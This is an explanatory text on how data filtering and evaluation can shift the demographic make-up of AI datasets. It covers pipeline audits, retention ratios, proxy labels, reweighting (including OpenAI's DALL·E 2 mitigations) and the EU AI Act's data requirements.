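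Prompts from logs rarely come with correct answers, so another language model often judges the replies. The judge may share some groups' views more than others'. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared 23 models' ratings of how polite, intimate or offensive texts were with ratings from different groups of people. When not told whose view to take, the models matched college-educated raters best, and most matched white raters more closely than Black or Asian raters. Telling a model to answer as a member of a minority group tended to move its ratings further from that group's. Such a judge could misjudge replies to some groups even if the test had the right share of prompts from each.

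### When separate group scores are enough

A test set does not have to mirror the users if developers report a score for each group. *Gender Shades* deliberately used a mix of people that matches no country's population. This made its results for darker-skinned women informative, because a test set that mirrored the population of Finland, for example, would have included hardly any of them.

A test can over-represent a small group with little loss of precision in the overall score. Suppose developers can test the system with accuracies of 95 and 70 percent on 500 items. If they take 25 from the smaller group, as in the skewed test, that group's score has a standard error of 9 points. With 250 from each group, the standard error falls to 3 points. Weighting the two scores by the groups' shares of use then gives the overall accuracy of 90 percent, with a standard error of 1.2 points, about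 the same as for a test that sampled the groups in proportion to their use.

Reporting scores separately for each group works only if the developers know which group each item belongs to, have enough items from each group, and choose items typical of how that group uses the system. The last condition is the hardest to check. If a filter has removed most of the dim photographs, the smaller group's score is 80 percent instead of 70, and reporting that score separately does not correct the error.

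Separate scores can also miss a problem that affects a combination of groups. Suppose a program is tested on four groups of equal size, and its error rate is 1 percent for lighter-skinned men, 5 percent each for lighter-skinned women and darker-skinned men, and 35 percent for darker-skinned women. A report by gender would show a 20 percent error rate for women, and a report by skin tone would show the same rate for darker-skinned people, but neither would show the 35 percent rate for darker-skinned women. Scoring each combination separately finds such cases but leaves fewer items in each group.

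Reports often leave out groups with too few items. Occhipinti and colleagues removed demographic categories with too little data to give stable results, so their comparison covers only men and women, people aged 18 to 69, and Asian, Black and white raters. A reader could easily take a group's absence to mean that there was no problem to report.

Reliable scores for each group let people use an imperfect system more safely. Drukker and colleagues suggest that a model that is accurate for only some groups can be valuable if hospitals use it only where it does well and its limits are clearly documented. The competition's five scans give a hospital no basis for deciding whether to use a model for Alaska Native and Pacific Islander patients.

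## Measuring and correcting a change in composition

Developers can measure how each step of a pipeline affects different groups if they keep a sample of the raw pool. If they have deleted the pool, they can compare the finished dataset with a reference population, but they can't tell which step caused a difference.

### Auditing a pipeline

The developers first draw a random sample from the raw pool. They number every item and store the sample where no later step can delete anything from it.

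Developers then attach a group label or a proxy label to each item before any filtering. A dialect classifier may recognise more African American Language (AAL) in clean text than in messy text. If developers relabelled the data after every filter, AAL's share could seem to grow only because the classifier missed less of it in the cleaner text.

Next, they run the pipeline on the whole pool and look up which of the sampled items survived each step. Deduplicating the sample alone would miss almost all the copies, because in a random sample of one page in 10,000, nearly every copy of a sampled page would be in the rest of the pool.

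Developers calculate each step's retention rates from the sampled items that reached it. Suppose 400 sampled pages from group A reach a filter, which keeps 120 of them (30 percent). The filter also keeps 1,600 of 4,000 pages from everyone else (40 percent), so the retention ratio is 0.75. To get the 95 percent confidence interval, developers divide and multiply the ratio by this factor:

**factor = e^(1.96 × √((1 − rate for A) ÷ items kept from A + (1 − rate for the rest) ÷ items kept from the rest))**

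Here the factor is about 1.17 and the interval runs from 0.64 to 0.88, so the filter almost certainly keeps a smaller share of group A's pages. If the sample had only 40 pages from group A and the filter kept 12, the interval would run from 0.47 to 1.21, and the filter could be keeping either a smaller or a larger share. Measuring a filter's effect on a small group therefore requires a large sample. If group A wrote 0.1 percent of the pool, developers would have to sample about 400,000 pages to get 400 from that group.

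Developers also compare groups' retention rates within each source to check whether a group loses more text only because of where it publishes. *Data Caricatures* found that 12 of 16 filters scored tweets in African American Language (AAL) higher than hip hop lyrics. Two audits of the same filter could therefore produce different retention rates for AAL if one pool contained more lyrics.

### Tools that check the code

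In a large project, the step that changes the composition may be one line in a long program that several people have edited. The free tool mlinspect looks for such lines. It works out the sequence of operations in a data-preparation script, counts each group before and after every operation, and warns the user if the proportions change by more than a chosen threshold.

*Lightweight Inspection of Data Preprocessing in Native Machine Learning Pipelines* (Grafberger, Stoyanovich and Schelter, 2021) illustrates such a change with a table of six people, three aged 60 and three aged 20. One line of code keeps only the people from County A, who are two of the 60-year-olds and one of the 20-year-olds. The share of 60-year-olds rises from 50% to 67%, although the code doesn't filter on age. With six people this could easily be chance, but the same filter could produce the same shift in a table of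 six million.

Grafberger, Guha and colleagues (2021) demonstrate *mlinspect* on a script that prepares patient records. The script keeps only patients from certain counties, and county is correlated with race in the example data. The tool highlights the line that changes the patients' racial make-up, and the user can add another county to the list and rerun the check. The tool also tracks which original record each row came from, so it can still count patients by race after the script drops the race column.

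Its threshold applies to one operation at a time, so it might miss ten operations that each have a retention ratio of 0.95 and together cut a group's odds by 40 percent. Comparing the first table with the last as well would show this combined effect.

In *Fairness-Aware Instrumentation of Preprocessing Pipelines for Machine Learning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2020) ran a similar tool, fair-DAGs, on a script that deletes incomplete rows from real data, the 1994 US census. Among people earning more than $50,000, the script removed 6 percent of the women and 3.9 percent of the men. The paper describes the women's rate as twice the men's, but it is about 1.5 times as high. The retention ratio was 0.98, so women's share of the high earners barely changed. The gap was wider for some combinations of race and sex. Among women on lower incomes, the script removed 17.1 percent of those listed as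 Asian or Pacific Islander and 8.9 percent of those listed as white, a retention ratio of 0.91.

An audit can also show that a step changes the demographic make-up of the data very little. In a dataset of criminal defendants from Florida, Yang and colleagues found that a filter on arrest dates removed 18.5 percent of the men with high risk scores and 16.7 percent of the women.

These tools, like Equiflow, work on tables that already have a column for the group. Without one, auditors have to rely on proxy labels.

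### Checking the proxy labels

The three native speakers who rated texts for *Data Caricatures* had all studied linguistics. They first judged whether documents from C4 that the dialect classifier had labelled AAL contained identifiable features of AAL, and they agreed with one another fairly well (kappa = 0.75). The table shows how often they confirmed the label.

| Classifier's probability of AAL | Documents in C4 | Confirmed by native speakers |
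|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
| Above 0.9 | 120 | 23.0% |

The speakers tended to confirm fewer labels when the classifier assigned higher probabilities. This may be because it mislabels lists of search terms and artists' names. It was trained on tweets, where such names presumably often appear alongside AAL, so a page containing little else could get a higher probability than a real conversation, in which most words are common to all varieties of English.

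Developers who doubt a classifier's labels often raise its threshold, but that would have made these labels worse. *Data Caricatures* compared 16 filters on documents with an AAL probability of at least 0.8, so its finding that 13 filters gave AAL lower scores may partly reflect how filters treat lists of search terms. Those documents came from RedPajama-v2, not C4, so the share of mislabelled ones could be different. The native speakers read only documents that the classifier had picked out, so their answers don't show how much AAL it missed.

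Mislabelled documents can hide a gap in retention or create a false one. Suppose only 40 of every 100 documents labelled as African American Language (AAL) contain it, and a filter keeps 60 percent of the documents without the label. The apparent retention rate for AAL depends partly on what the other 60 documents are.

| Mislabelled documents | Kept from real AAL | Kept from mislabelled documents | Apparent rate for AAL |
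|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web pages | 30% | 60% | 48% |
| Music journalism | 30% | 80% | 60% |
| Lists of search terms | 60% | 10% | 30% |

If the mislabelled documents are ordinary web pages, a true gap of 30 percentage points is measured as 12. If they are well-written articles about rappers, the measured gap disappears. If they are lists of search terms, the filter appears to keep AAL at half the normal rate even though it keeps real AAL at the same rate as other text.

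Auditors can correct these errors by having people check a sample of the kept documents and a sample of the removed ones. In the music example, the filter keeps 600 of every 1,000 labelled documents. The checkers would find real AAL in about 20 percent of the kept documents, or 120, and in 70 percent of the removed ones, or 280. The filter therefore kept 120 of 400 real AAL documents, or 30 percent. Auditors can check removed documents only if copies were saved, which is another reason to store a sample of the raw pool.

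### Accuracy and privacy

Proxy labels differ in what they measure and in how much they expose about people. Keyword counts expose the least, because developers need only totals and don't have to store a label for each person. But they are crude, because they count mentions rather than authors and many words have other meanings. Hong and colleagues found that "black" and "white" mostly described clothes.

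What people write about themselves is usually more accurate, but most people don't state their ethnicity or sexual orientation on a website, and those who do may write differently from those who don't. The website owners published this information, but probably not so that someone could compile it into a searchable table of millions of people.

Classifiers can label every item, including those whose writers or subjects chose not to describe themselves. A face classifier has to process pictures of people who may not know they are in the dataset and who cannot correct its guesses. The guesses can be much less accurate for some groups, as the race labels were for Latino women in the audit by Hong and colleagues. A dialect classifier raises a similar problem if developers treat its output as the writer's race.

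Recorded data, such as the ethnicity in a patient's file, is generally the best evidence. It is also the most sensitive, because the same file may contain the patient's name and diagnoses. These records also have gaps, and filling them can mislead an audit. Yang and colleagues give the example of a script that replaces every missing gender with the most common one. If that is "male", women's share of the table falls even though the script has removed nobody.

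Developers can limit the harm by labelling only the audit sample, storing the labels apart from the data and keeping only the counts afterwards. A labelled sample is enough to measure a gap, but some corrections require a label for every item in the pool.

### Changing what the filter keeps

Developers can set quotas for groups, as DRoP does for classes, and keep, for example, the best-scoring 30 percent of each group's pages. Quotas prevent a group's share from falling, but they force developers to keep bad pages if a group doesn't have enough good ones. If 600 of a group's 1,000 pages are spam and the quota is 500, at least 100 of the pages kept will be spam.

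Separate thresholds for each group can have the same effect. In the earlier example of two groups whose average scores differ by 0.3 standard deviations, a threshold of 1 keeps 15.9 percent of the higher-scoring group and 9.7 percent of the other. Lowering the second group's threshold to 0.7 makes both rates 15.9 percent. Unlike a quota, fixed thresholds allow the rates to diverge again if the next batch of pages has different scores.

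Neither method changes how the filter ranks pages within a group. If a quality filter gives lower scores to text with more dialect features, a lower threshold for AAL admits the AAL pages closest to mainstream English. AAL regains its share of the dataset, but many of its most distinctive features may still be missing. A lower threshold also admits documents mislabelled as AAL, which may make up most of the documents with that label.

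Changing the reference corpus alters the ranking. In the earlier example, a phrase found in 1 of every 1,000 reference texts and 4 of every 1,000 web pages has a score of 0.2. Suppose developers replace a tenth of the reference corpus with transcripts of conversations, and 31 of every 1,000 transcripts contain the phrase. The phrase now appears in about 4 of every 1,000 reference texts, and its score rises to 0.5. But the classifier may learn to favour anything laid out like a transcript, so developers have to repeat the audit. Changing the corpus also doesn't affect blocklists or length rules elsewhere in the pipeline.

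Developers can also collect more text from a group, but it goes through the same pipeline. If the filters keep 5 percent of the group's pages, adding 10,000 pages yields only 500. *Data Caricatures* recommends involving AAL speakers in choosing the sources. It warns that collecting text without a community's consent can increase privacy risks and spread false ideas of how its members speak. It also cites a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that reply in mainstream English. Users may want a model to understand AAL but not write it, and adding text to the training data does not by itself produce that result.

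### Weighting the items that remain

Developers can also leave the filter alone and give more weight to the kind of item it tends to remove:

**weight = 1 ÷ chance of being kept**

During training, developers multiply the model's loss on each item by the item's weight. In an evaluation, an item with a weight of 2 counts as two items.

In the earlier example, a filter keeps 30 percent of one group's 1,000 pages and 50 percent of the other 9,000, leaving 300 and 4,500. The weights are 1 ÷ 0.3, or 3.33, for the group's pages and 1 ÷ 0.5, or 2, for the others. The weighted totals are 1,000 and 9,000, so the group again makes up 10 percent of the pool. If these pages were test items, and a system was right on 70 percent of the group's pages and 95 percent of the others, its score would be 93.4 percent without weights and 92.5 percent with them. The weighted score is correct for the whole pool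 if the system does as well on the removed pages in each set as on the kept ones.

Weighting by a group's retention rate assumes that the kept items are typical of the removed ones, which is often false. When developers subsample at random, the assumption holds, and they know each item's chance of being kept. But a filter with a fixed threshold keeps every page that scores above it and removes every page that scores below, so the kept pages stand in for removed pages that the filter scored differently. Giving the smaller group more weight would therefore not correct the earlier test with too few dim photographs.

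Weighting cannot restore a group that the filter removed entirely, because no data from that group remains to weight.

If a few items remain, weighting is possible but makes estimates noisy. Suppose the filter keeps only 10 of the group's 1,000 pages and half of the other 9,000. Each of the 10 gets a weight of 100, so a single mistake among them lowers the group's score by 10 percentage points and the overall score by 1 point. Statisticians summarise the loss of precision like this:

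**effective number of items = (sum of the weights)² ÷ sum of the squared weights**

The effective number of pages is about 850, so the overall average from the 4,510 weighted pages is roughly as precise as one from 850 unweighted pages. When the filter kept 300 of the group's pages, the effective number was about 4,700 out of 4,800, so weighting barely reduced precision. In training, heavy weights may also lead a model to memorise the few items that have them.

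Developers can cap the weights to reduce the noise, but this also undoes part of the correction. With a cap of 20, the 10 pages count as 200, which raises the group's share from 0.2 percent without weights to 2.2 percent, compared with 10 percent in the pool.

### How OpenAI reweighted the data for DALL·E 2

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company weighted the training data for its 2022 image generator. OpenAI had filtered violent and sexual pictures out of hundreds of millions of captioned images. It set the filters to catch nearly all such pictures, accepting that they would also remove many acceptable ones. The filters removed about 5 percent of the dataset, and most of the removed images did not break OpenAI's rules.

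To test the filters, OpenAI trained two versions of an earlier image generator, GLIDE, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. When asked for "a ceo", the version trained on the full data produced more men than women, while the other produced almost only men.

OpenAI suggested two causes. Pictures of women might be sexualised more often, and the filters might be biased. It then counted words in the captions and found that the filters had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14 percent and of "man" by 6 percent, a retention ratio of about 0.91. If the two words had been equally common before filtering, "woman" would have fallen from 50 to about 48 percent of their combined total. That drop seems too small to explain the change in the pictures of CEOs. The filters may have removed more women from some kinds of picture than from others, or the model may have amplified a small change.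 The counts also miss every picture of a woman whose caption doesn't contain the word "woman".

The company explained its correction with an example. If a dataset is half cat pictures and half dog pictures, and a filter removes 50 percent of the cats and 75 percent of the dogs, dogs make up only a third of what remains. Doubling the training loss on each dog picture restores the balance.

OpenAI did not want to choose the categories by hand, so it trained a classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, using equal numbers of each:

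**weight = probability of "unfiltered" ÷ probability of "filtered"**

An image with an 80 percent probability of coming from the unfiltered data gets a weight of 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4. In the cat and dog example, dogs make up 50 percent of the unfiltered data and 33 percent of the filtered data, so a dog picture gets a weight of 50 ÷ 33, or about 1.5, and a cat picture gets 50 ÷ 67, or about 0.75. These weights restore the even split between cats and dogs, and no one has to label the animals.

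OpenAI deliberately kept this classifier simple. A very accurate one might have learned the filters' exact rule and given every image that passed the same weight, which would have left the change in composition uncorrected. A simpler classifier detects only broad categories that the filters made less common. It may still give extra weight to borderline images because they resemble the removed ones, which would partly undo the filtering.

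After reweighting, the net change in frequency was a 1 percent rise for one word and a 1 percent fall for the other. OpenAI seems to list the words in the wrong order, so it is unclear which one rose, but the gap between the changes shrank from 8 percentage points to 2. The retrained model also behaved much more like the one trained on unfiltered data, although OpenAI gives no figures for the pictures it produced. OpenAI aimed only to undo the filters' effect, and a model that fully matched the unfiltered one would still draw more male than female CEOs.

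### Documenting what each step removed

People who use somebody else's dataset usually receive only the finished version. To judge how filtering changed the data, they need the order of the steps, each filter's version and threshold, and the number of items before and after each step, broken down by group where labels exist. They also need to know how the developers made the labels and how often people who checked them agreed. A figure such as "0.03 percent AAL" means little if native speakers would reject most of the labels.

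OpenAI's account is more informative than most, but it reports exact changes for only two words. It also gives no word counts for deduplication, which removed almost a quarter of the dataset, far more than the safety filters did.

Publishing counts for very small groups can reveal private information. If a table shows that a rule removed both of a hospital's Bangladeshi patients because they had no HIV test, anyone who knows them learns something about their medical care. Developers can merge such groups or withhold their counts, but they should say so, since readers may otherwise assume that the rule removed nobody.

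### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act will make parts of such an audit a legal duty for high-risk systems. The European Commission's current text requires the companies that develop these systems (providers) to examine their training, validation and test data for biases likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Providers must take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases, and must identify gaps in the data that stop them from complying. The rules also cover how providers label and clean the data, so a balanced raw pool would probably be a poor defence if a filter then removed most of one group.

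The Act does not specify how representative data must be to count as "sufficiently representative", and it sets no limit on how much retention may differ between groups. It also requires data to be as complete and free of errors as possible. A provider who deletes every incomplete record to meet that standard could make the data less representative. However, a provider can meet the requirements with a combination of datasets, filling gaps in one with data from another.

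None of these duties applied yet in early December 2026, because an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, had postponed them when it came into force on 27 July 2026. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Article 10 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the earlier deadline for the listed uses as 2 August 2026.

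Systems on the market by those dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly. A company could release a hiring tool in November 2027 and stay outside Article 10 for years by not significantly changing its design. The exception is high-risk systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

To check a dataset for ethnic skew, an auditor needs to know or guess people's ethnicity. EU data protection law allows the use of such *special categories of personal data*, which also include health and sexual orientation, only on limited grounds. Article 10 of the EU AI Act originally had an exception for detecting and correcting bias, but only for providers of high-risk systems. An amendment replaced this with a broader exception in a new Article 4a, which also covers organisations that use high-risk systems and providers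 and users of other AI systems and models. The new exception could therefore apply to an audit of the data filters for a language model.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) justifies the change by noting that harmful bias can arise in these cases too, for example in tools that score applications for public permits. Article 4a already applies, so companies can use it to prepare for Article 10. For everyone except providers of high-risk systems, Article 4a permits checks for bias but does not require them.

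The processing must be strictly necessary, and Article 4a sets six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect it, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
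- Its records explain why it needed sensitive data.

Despite these safeguards, the EU's data protection authorities in January 2026 listed the use of sensitive data for this purpose among their main concerns about the proposal, according to the legal news site Mondaq.

The conditions also affect how developers can conduct audits. The ban on access by other parties seems to rule out sending photographs to an outside company for labelling by race. The deletion rule may prevent developers from keeping a sample labelled by ethnicity for the next version of a filter. They can keep the counts and the labelling instructions, but they may have to label a new sample each time.
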